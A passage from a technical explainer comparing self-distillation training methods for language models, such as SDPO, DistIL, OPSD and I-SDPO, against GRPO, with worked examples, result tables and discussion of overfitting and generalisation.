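where x is the problem, f is the feedback, and the sum runs over every position in the attempt. The dot stands for all the tokens that could come next. Training treats the second distribution as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback, which would make the two distributions identical.

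This loss gives every possible next token its own advantage:

SDPO: log π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

GRPO: reward − mean reward of the group

A developer can add SDPO to an existing GRPO program mainly by replacing GRPO's advantage formula with SDPO's. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues calculate separate advantages for only the 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and treat the rest as a single group.

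With a self-teacher, information about the grading rule comes only from the feedback. Scoring more tokens adds none, as with an external teacher. The self-teacher assigns credit by using the model's existing knowledge to connect the feedback to particular tokens.

### A function that wrongly includes n

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the prompt asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so the list includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n", and the simplest correction is to remove the "+ 1".

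The table uses invented probabilities and base-2 logarithms. For GRPO, it assumes that two of the eight attempts passed.

| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| range | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| n | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| + | 0.85 | 0.10 | −3.09 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.04 | −0.25 |

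SDPO penalises the plus sign heavily and hardly changes the other tokens. The "1" is wrong too, but it is the obvious continuation once the model has written "n +".

SDPO also supplies a replacement for the token the model wrote. Suppose the feedback raises the probability of a closing bracket after "n" from 0.12 to 0.85. The bracket then gets an advantage of +2.82 even though the model never wrote it, whereas GRPO can only reward tokens that appear in an attempt.

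With the real model, most scores were close to zero, and the self-teacher identified the error without access to a correct solution. In another example, a function used a Python `set`, and the self-teacher's likely alternatives included `dict`, which, unlike `set`, preserves the order of its elements.

### Keeping the self-teacher stable

If the self-teacher always uses the policy's latest weights, every update also changes the teacher. A bad update can then distort the scores that determine the next one. Hübotter and colleagues compared this arrangement with three more stable teachers. The table shows accuracy on programming problems during the first 90 training steps.

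| Self-teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest policy | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen starting model | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Slowly updated | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Anchored to the starting model | 50.6% | 45.6% |

The slowly updated teacher keeps its own copy of the weights. Each update replaces them with 99% of their old values plus 1% of the current model's. After about 69 updates, the starting weights' share falls to half. The anchored teacher instead combines probabilities from the starting model and the current model, both of which see the feedback. At each position, it adds 99% of the starting model's log-probability for a token to 1% of the current model's, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

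Training with the latest policy as teacher eventually broke down. The three stable teachers produced similar results, and their ranking is uncertain because each had three runs, with standard errors of up to 0.9 points. The evidence for restraining the teacher is therefore much stronger than the evidence for letting it improve. However, the teacher's accuracy rose during training, and the policy became more accurate than the original self-teacher.

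Hübotter and colleagues also recommend replacing KL divergence with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. If the remaining probability in the plus-sign example goes to other tokens, the KL divergence at that position is about 2.3 bits and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.5 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed one bit, which limits how much a single position can contribute to the loss. The researchers used it for their science and tool-use experiments, but their main programming run used the ordinary KL loss given above.

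### Results on programming problems

In their main experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Feedback during training came from a random half of each problem's tests, and the final evaluation used all of them.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7% |
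| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generations, and its advantage was largest on medium and hard problems. Two other policy-gradient methods did no better than GRPO.

The model trained on the same problems used to evaluate it, making about 156 attempts at each over 80 steps. The experiment therefore measures how well SDPO learns to solve a fixed set of problems, and gives little evidence of how well it would do on new ones. This also limits the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard without this training.

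In the fine-tuning version, the model learned from corrected second attempts: the self-teacher wrote new answers, and the policy imitated the ones that passed. This version took twice as many generations per step as SDPO and scored 6.1 points lower. It was also simpler than RLTF-SD, so the result is not a direct comparison between RLTF-SD and SDPO.

When the environment returns only pass or fail, SDPO can also use a successful attempt at a problem as feedback for the failed ones. Across four sciences and a tool-use task, with two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but the gap varied widely by task. With Olmo3-7B-Instruct, SDPO led by 23 points in chemistry but trailed by 3 points in both biology and tool use.

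### Separate scores or one average?

Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses the content of the feedback and gives different tokens different advantages. To separate these two effects, Hübotter and colleagues tested three versions of SDPO on the programming problems. The full version scored many possible tokens at each position, and the second scored only the most likely one. The third averaged the scores over a whole attempt, so every token got the same advantage, as in GRPO.

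The full version did best, followed by the version with one scored token per position and then the version with a single average, which still beat GRPO. SDPO's gain therefore came partly from judging each attempt better overall and partly from assigning credit to particular tokens.

One likely reason for the first part is that a self-teacher's average can distinguish between two failed programs. A program with a single wrong token and one with an unworkable algorithm both get a reward of 0, but the self-teacher may disagree much more with the second.

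### Model size and forgetting

Among Qwen3 models, SDPO beat GRPO only slightly at the smallest sizes and by much more at the larger ones. In a separate test with Qwen2.5, it beat GRPO at 7 billion parameters but did worse at 1.5 billion. Hübotter and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters in these comparisons, so the trend may not continue at the scale of the strongest models. For weak models, combining the self-teacher's scores with GRPO's advantages helped.

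They also tested how much of its other skills the model lost while training on the programming problems.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Hard user requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
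| Average | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

The average score fell slightly less with SDPO than with GRPO, and the model learned more about the target task. However, SDPO still reduced the creative-writing score by about a fifth. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers lowered the average further, to 41.4, which fits the earlier finding that training on a model's own attempts helps preserve its skills.

### Training on one hard problem

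GRPO can't learn from a problem until at least one attempt passes. SDPO can learn from error messages before then, so a developer can use it to search for the first solution to a single hard problem. The model makes a batch of 16 attempts, receives feedback on each, updates its weights, and tries again.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved. On nine very hard ones, fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts contained a solution. They compared SDPO with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with a long conversation in which the model saw feedback on its earlier attempts.

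| Search method | Very hard problems: chance of a solution within 2,750 attempts | Average attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling | 41.5% | 2,180 |
| Conversation with feedback | 35.6% | 2,121 |
| SDPO | 53.2% | 1,739 |

SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22% chance of finding a solution, but this is the most favourable way to describe the result. When an unsuccessful search is counted as 2,750 attempts, repeated sampling needed on average only about 1.25 times as many attempts as SDPO, and SDPO needed more attempts than repeated sampling on four of the nine problems. The comparison also leaves out computing time, and SDPO has to update the model's weights.

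SDPO did solve one problem that neither alternative solved within 2,750 attempts. Its first solution came after 321 attempts, or about 20 updates.

When the self-teacher wrote new solutions after one round of feedback, its success rate was 0% on most of the hard problems. Surprisingly, its token scores could still guide the policy toward a solution over many updates. A self-teacher can apparently score a bad token lower, or a better one higher, without being able to solve the problem.

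The model can also improve the feedback before the self-teacher uses it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a variant in which the model diagnoses each failure and keeps a list of lessons. The self-teacher's prompt can then include these notes as well as the raw error message.

### Hints at the faulty turn

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one rollout, and a single mistake can have almost no effect on the final grade. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company trained its commercial coding model in 2026 with a more selective form of self-distillation.

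Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives a "Tool not found" error, and then continues successfully. Cursor inserts a short hint listing the available tools just before the faulty turn. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher one. A KL loss then trains the model to match these probabilities without the hint.

The extra loss applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout. The self-teacher therefore does not have to rescore hundreds of thousands of tokens because of one local mistake. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, where a final test result provides little guidance. The company found the method practical, but it reports no comparison with and without the hints, so we do not know how much they helped.

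### Labelling good and bad phrases

A developer can also turn a critique into token rewards without using a self-teacher. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, train a separate model to mark the phrases that a critique praises or criticises. Their method has three stages:

1. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and lists good and poor phrases from the answer.
2. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce both the critique and the lists.
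3. During reinforcement learning, this model labels new answers. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and every other token gets 0.

PPO then converts these rewards into advantages. A label also affects the tokens before it, and its influence shrinks by about 5% per token in a typical setup. A token 20 positions before a poor phrase therefore gets about 36% of the penalty.

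| Test | PPO with one score per answer | Text2Grad without initial reasoning | Text2Grad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: similarity to human-written ones (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming: average of four tests | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions: AlpacaEval | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad did best on all three tasks, but its advantage depended on the quality of the labels. When GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning about the answer, Text2Grad did worse than PPO on programming and general questions. Labelling more text didn't help. The usual version labelled about 30% of the tokens in summaries, and a version that labelled about 70%, many of them function words, scored only 0.196.

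The reward model also made many mistakes. GPT-4o agreed with 84% of the reward model's "bad" token labels on programming answers, but only 46% on general questions. In the programming comparison, PPO appears to have used a score from a learned reward model, so the result doesn't show that labelled phrases work better than grades from unit tests.

Some faults, such as omissions, have no phrase to label. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the labels penalise the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor". A self-teacher could in principle handle an omission better, by raising the probability of the missing words where they belong. But the policy itself would have to interpret the critique, whereas Text2Grad can use another model for that.

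### Why a better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that moving the policy toward a better self-teacher will improve the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail and proposes a different loss.

Suppose a problem has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 and a bad answer worth 0. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the argument. Each update is a small step in the direction that reduces its loss.

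| Policy | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Student after a cross-entropy step | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The teacher is better on average, but the reverse KL step makes the student worse. Reverse KL depends on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. The student gives the mediocre answer 12 times as often as the teacher does, so the update sharply lowers that answer's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives often.

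The proposed method, DistIL, uses forward cross-entropy:

−Σ π_teacher(token) × log π_student(token)

A small step on this loss moves the student directly toward the teacher's probabilities. In the table, the student moves a tenth of the way, which raises its average reward by a tenth of the gap between its average and the teacher's. The proof assumes small, idealised steps, a fixed set of partial answers, and a student that can represent the teacher's changes.

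The drop in the example is temporary. If the teacher stayed the same, repeated reverse KL steps would eventually make the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the student's reward would rise. The problem is more serious in SDPO, where the teacher changes with the feedback and training may stop long before the student matches it.

Cross-entropy is also more practical because it can be estimated from examples of what the teacher would write next, without access to the teacher's probabilities. The teacher could therefore be a closed commercial model, or even a person who suggests the next words at selected points.

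### Crediting earlier decisions

The second objection to SDPO is that it can fail to correct mistakes whose effects appear later. Suppose the student picks an unsuitable data structure in line 3 of a program, but the self-teacher's probabilities differ from the student's only in line 40, where the structure is used. SDPO then adjusts the tokens in line 40 but provides no signal to correct the choice in line 3 that caused the problem.

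DistIL adds a second term to each token's update, based on the average cross-entropy over all later tokens. This term makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to text that the student and self-teacher predict differently. The average also includes the self-teacher's uncertainty, so the term also discourages tokens that lead to passages with many reasonable continuations.

Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the simpler update gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while the full update, which includes an extra term, reaches 2/5. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a similar term for SDPO and found no measurable benefit. The theoretical problem is real, but it may not matter much on the tasks in SDPO's experiments, or the noise from the extra term may cancel the benefit.

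In experiments, DistIL usually did somewhat better than SDPO:

| Task | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

These differences are smaller than some of the variation between research groups' results. In biology, SDPO with Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% in this comparison but 56.8% in the original one. In physics, it scored 72.4% here and DistIL scored 80.8%, but Hübotter and colleagues reached 80.6% with SDPO after choosing settings for that subject. The results consistently favour DistIL, but better settings for SDPO might close much of the gap.

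Another test used 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in any of 512 attempts. The self-teacher received a correct solution to each problem. Training with GRPO left scores unchanged, while training with DistIL raised them. On AIME 2025, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

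### Using a worked solution as the feedback

Many mathematics datasets contain worked solutions, but ordinary pass-or-fail training uses only their final answers. On-Policy Self-Distillation, or OPSD, gives the self-teacher the whole solution. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that contains the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in the model's own way. As in SDPO, the self-teacher scores the tokens of an attempt that the student made without seeing the solution, and doesn't write an answer itself.

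Because the solution exists before the attempt, it can't include feedback on the student's particular mistake. The self-teacher has to infer the mistake by comparing the attempt with the solution.

Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher frozen and found that the choice of divergence made a large difference. A 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 36.7% accuracy on AIME 2025. After 50 steps, it scored 43.9% with forward KL, 37.5% with reverse KL and 36.9% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the teacher is fixed, forward KL has the same gradient at each token as DistIL's cross-entropy, so this result supports DistIL's choice of loss, though it comes from one small model and a 30-problem test.

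The student and self-teacher often differed most on words such as "wait" and "alright" rather than on the mathematics. OPSD limits how much each possible token can contribute to the loss, which stopped these words from dominating it and prevented a collapse in accuracy. nrehiew argues that this is a general problem with dense signals, which score every token but are a more biased guide to success than a verified final answer.

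The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best result | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO on the smallest model. On the larger ones, its best results were less than a point ahead of GRPO's, and its results at step 100 were behind GRPO's best. SDPO showed the opposite pattern, with larger models gaining more. OPSD's clearest advantage was efficiency. It used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Raising OPSD's limit to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement.

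Fine-tuning on the same solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' brevity, which taught the models to write less reasoning at test time. OPSD avoided this because the student trained on its own text.

OPSD's benefit may come only partly from the solutions. Zhao and colleagues had the student answer directly while the self-teacher used the model's reasoning mode, and then tested the student in reasoning mode. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) later used the same setup but removed the solution from the teacher's prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still showed much of the improvement, so the student may mainly have been learning to use a skill it already had.

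*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a solution to a different problem sometimes worked better than the correct one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) found that solutions from a larger model helped about as much when their final answers were wrong as when they were right. Correct and incorrect solutions pushed nearly every token in the same direction. Their effects differed mainly at the final answer, which accounts for little of the loss.

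## Is it the feedback that produces the gains from self-distillation?

SDPO's self-teacher can see environment output, such as an error message, and a correct solution from another attempt. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two by changing the self-teacher's prompt and training on the LiveCodeBench problems for 60 steps. Before this training, the model scored 27.9%.

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's own accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
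| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| One of the model's correct solutions | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Environment output alone raised the student's accuracy by 12.0 points, a correct solution alone by 14.7, and both together by 20.4. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt was counterproductive. With it, the self-teacher's new answer got the same environment output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% without it.

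The "both" row is easy to misread because SDPO's standard prompt includes the error message only when no attempt in the group has passed. On a problem with a 10% pass rate, about 57% of groups of eight contain a correct solution, so the error message would appear only in the other 43%. If the ablation used this prompt, solutions and error messages mostly went to different groups, and the 48.3% doesn't measure how much an error message helps a self-teacher that already has a solution.

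### Learning from errors alone

In a May 2026 blog post, Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that SDPO relies mainly on the correct solutions. They tested this on FiNER, a task of labelling financial terms in company filings, by allowing only one attempt per problem, so the self-teacher was never given another, successful attempt at the same problem. The model learned much less than it did with eight attempts.

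Part of the drop could come from training on an eighth as many attempts. But when the model also wrote a diagnosis of each failure and kept a list of lessons, one attempt per problem was enough to match SDPO with eight. This version also had no correct solutions to learn from.

Their full method, RESD, also saves correct solutions for later use. The table gives results on problems outside the training set, taken from the accompanying paper, *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*. In Manufactoria, the model has to use an unfamiliar language to write programs that check a tape of coloured symbols for a pattern.

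| Test | Untrained | SDPO, one attempt | RESD, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiNER | 39.3% | 40.9% | 53.7% |
| Manufactoria, programs that pass every test | 0.4% | 1.0% | 35.8% |
| Manufactoria, individual tests passed | 25.3% | 37.7% | 77.0% |

SDPO learned something from error messages on Manufactoria, since its programs passed more of the individual tests, but it almost never got a whole program right. RESD still passed 60.2% of the individual tests without its saved solutions, and 51.4% without the written diagnoses.

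The diagnoses contained no outside information, because the same model wrote them from the same error messages. The improvement came from identifying the error before scoring the tokens. In one case, a program rejected any tape that began with a symbol outside the pattern. The model identified the faulty state in its diagnosis, and a rule to skip such symbols was added to the list of lessons.

RESD's training was sometimes unstable. On another task, simulating bouncing objects, its results got worse after about 60 steps. The researchers suggest switching to GRPO once the model succeeds often enough.

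### Tests on new problems

SDPO's main programming result came from testing the model on the problems it had trained on. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. They also re-examined SDPO's science and tool-use results and OPSD's mathematics results, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

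For programming, they split LiveCodeBench v6 into two halves and trained on one for 200 steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four runs. The results on training problems use test cases the model had not seen.

| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
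| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO overfitted to the training problems themselves, not just to particular test cases, since its programs for those problems passed unseen tests. It also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than GRPO did.

The original comparison also stopped at a point that favoured SDPO. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems, as Hübotter and colleagues had found, but on the two Qwen models GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

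The models trained on half of LiveCodeBench v6, which is only about 65 problems, and made roughly 780 attempts at each one over 200 steps. This makes overfitting likely, and SDPO might do better with more varied problems. But GRPO trained on the same problems and still improved on new ones.

In science and tool use, the two methods produced similar final results on the subject the model had trained on. Across five subjects, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. The model improved faster at first with SDPO, which kept a clear lead in chemistry, but GRPO did clearly better in tool use.

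The difference was larger on the subjects the model had not trained on. Training on one of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. In the worst case, training on physics reduced tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to 12.5%, though the result varied widely between runs. The exception was training on tool use, where SDPO raised average accuracy on the other subjects by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

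SDPO's learning rate in these experiments was ten times GRPO's, because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate. Larger updates may account for some of the damage to other subjects.

### Copying the teacher's reasoning mode

OPSD's teacher had a worked solution and Qwen3's reasoning mode, while the student had neither. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions when it answers directly. Before training, it scored 19.3%.

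| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's reasoning mode on | Teacher's reasoning mode off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solution to the problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Turning on the teacher's reasoning mode produced nearly all of the improvement, and showing it the correct solution added nothing. The students had learned to reason at length even with their own reasoning mode off. Their answers were several times longer, and many contained a stray end-of-reasoning marker.

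With the students' reasoning mode on, as in OPSD's original tests, Qwen3-8B started at 63.1%, and all six versions in the table reached between 64.5% and 65.3%. The differences between versions are too small to show which kind of help mattered.

Removing the solution did lower the scores of the two smallest models. With a reasoning teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% with the correct solution and 34.4% with no solution. But it scored 46.1% with a solution to a different problem, so the content of the correct solution wasn't responsible for the gain.

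*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* reports that replacing a problem's solution with an unrelated one can reduce accuracy, but that more complete solutions don't consistently help more. The solution's relevance therefore seems to matter in some setups, though much of the gain from on-policy self-distillation doesn't depend on it.

### Does the update point toward higher reward?

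An ideal self-teacher would raise the student's probability of every correct answer by the same factor and make wrong answers correspondingly less likely. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, for such a teacher, the self-distillation gradient and the policy gradient point in the same direction. They then measure how closely the two directions agree in practice.

For a small update, the change in expected reward is approximately

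step size × (gradient of expected reward · update direction)

The dot product in brackets is positive when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. The cosine of that angle is a convenient measure of agreement: 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The measurement had four steps:

1. Run each training method on the untrained model with a learning rate of zero, so that the weights never change.
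2. Average the gradients over 64 iterations for OPSD or 8 for SDPO, and then over four runs.
3. Run GRPO on problems outside the training set in the same way, to estimate the direction that would raise reward on new problems.
4. Calculate the cosine between the two averaged gradients.

The programming results were as follows, with estimated errors.

| Model | GRPO on training problems | SDPO on training problems |
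| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO was less aligned than GRPO with the direction that would help on new problems, and on Qwen3-8B it pointed partly the opposite way. In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD on the four Qwen models also pointed partly the opposite way, with cosines from −0.205 to −0.067. On Olmo, the cosines for both OPSD and GRPO were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

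These cosines are weaker evidence than the accuracy tests because the reference gradients were noisy, extremely so in mathematics. Adhinarta and colleagues measure this noise by dividing the variance between runs by the squared length of the average gradient. Four unrelated gradients of equal length would score 4. The mathematics references scored between 3.4 and 4.0, and the programming references between 2.0 and 3.2.

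The cosines also describe only the first small step, so a negative cosine doesn't rule out a large improvement later. OPSD with a reasoning teacher had a negative cosine on Qwen3-8B, yet it raised direct-answer accuracy by at least 13.8 points over a full run. Adhinarta and colleagues attribute the gain to the student copying the teacher's reasoning style.

### Losing the habit of doubt

Learning from a teacher that is given the answer can also change how a model reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied expressions of doubt such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". These words can mark the point where a model detects a possible mistake and tries another approach.

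They first gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different amounts of help with 100 mathematics problems and counted ten such words in its answers.

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer rewritten from a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
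| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model with the full solution in its prompt has little reason to express doubt. A student without the solution may still need to.

To see whether this matters, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. When the model had written those answers without help, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them with full solutions in its prompt, accuracy fell to 20.2%. The assisted answers were also about six times shorter, so this test can't separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

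On-policy training had a similar effect. With the full solution in the self-teacher's prompt, SDPO lowered the model's performance on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO slightly raised it. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. Updating the teacher during training made the problem worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

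Kim and colleagues also tried to suppress doubt without self-distillation. They ran GRPO but gave each of the ten words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This is evidence that suppressing doubt can reduce accuracy, but words like "check" and "likely" have other uses, and penalising them everywhere may disrupt reasoning in other ways.

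### When shorter answers are better

Hübotter and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. SDPO's answers were more accurate than GRPO's and, on average, less than a third as long. With Olmo in chemistry, they were up to 11 times shorter.

Some expressions of doubt are useless. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model repeated a calculation four times, wrote that it was going in circles, and then chose the wrong answer, using 5,549 tokens in all. The SDPO model got the right answer in 764 tokens.

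The two groups' results most likely differ because they tested different kinds of generalisation. The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the same types appear in training and testing. The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems and tested on separate competitions. A model that has practised a type of question many times has less need to consider alternatives.

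Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to lower its training score relative to GRPO. On new competition problems, SDPO did worse than the untrained model, and its score fell most when it had trained on the fewest problems.

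The October results fit this account. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average in the other subjects by 16.6 points. The shorter answers worked well for familiar question types and may have left the model less able to handle others.

### Combining the self-teacher with grades

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantage estimates are biased. With enough attempts, GRPO's average update points toward higher reward, while SDPO's points toward the self-teacher, which may be wrong. But SDPO's updates are much less noisy. Adhinarta and colleagues confirmed the difference in noise on programming tasks, where SDPO scored at most 0.043 on their noise measure and GRPO at least 2.076.

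One response is to combine the two:

advantage = λ × GRPO advantage + (1 − λ) × SDPO advantage

With λ at 0.9, the combination did much better than SDPO alone on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose self-teacher was unreliable, but slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter model. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that the grade-based signal can be harmful when the starting model is strong. But they measured this after 80 steps on the training problems, the setting in which the October study also found SDPO ahead, so the result may not hold in longer runs or on new problems.

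Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, choose between GRPO and self-distillation for each problem. The model makes 16 attempts. If any attempt passes, they train the model on all 16 with GRPO. If all fail and a reference solution is available, they use self-distillation on the group, with the solution in the teacher's prompt.

For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of self-distillation is therefore (1 − p)¹⁶. That chance is 18.5% at a pass rate of 0.1 but only 0.3% at a pass rate of 0.3, so the self-teacher has less influence as the model improves.

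The researchers use a simplified model to explain why this should help. Suppose the reward is highest at one setting of the weights and the self-teacher's loss is lowest at another. If training minimises the reward loss plus λ times the self-teacher's loss, and both losses have the same curvature, the policy ends up λ/(1 + λ) of the way from the first setting to the second. With λ at 1, it stops halfway, and it reaches the best reward only if λ falls to zero.

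They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on four sciences.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 56.7% |
| SDPO | 65.7% |
| Self-distillation for every failed attempt, GRPO for the rest | 66.0% |
| I-SDPO | 70.3% |

I-SDPO beat SDPO by 4.6 points and did best in every subject. It also beat the version that used self-distillation for every failed attempt. The researchers attribute this second result to GRPO's need for failed attempts to compare with successful ones.

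The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model and one benchmark. Their results also appear to vary between runs. In an appendix, they report 68.2% for the same default settings, with physics at 67.4% instead of 75.3%, and note that the curves there come from single runs. Their GRPO baseline is also low. Hübotter and colleagues' tuned version averaged about 71% on the same four subjects with the same model, although the details of the two tests may differ. I-SDPO is a sensible way to limit the self-teacher's bias, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

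### Solutions and critiques have different effects

Most of the evidence against self-distillation comes from teachers with solutions in their prompts. Kim and colleagues used solutions throughout, while Adhinarta and colleagues used worked solutions in mathematics and the model's own correct attempts in science. Only the latter group's programming experiment included error messages, but it used SDPO's standard prompt, which omits them whenever a correct attempt is available. I-SDPO's gains also come from solutions, so they aren't evidence that models learn from error messages or critiques.

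*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) also found that SDPO did worse than its baseline in mathematics. It suggests that the likely cause is the lack of feedback, since a mathematics grader returns only pass or fail.

A direct comparison suggests critiques provide a better signal than solutions. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and had other models identify the errors. They then measured how the self-teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error, compared with error-free parts of the same answer. The table shows results, in standard deviations, for Qwen3-1.7B on the easier mathematics problems. A useful signal would be positive in the first column and negative in the second.

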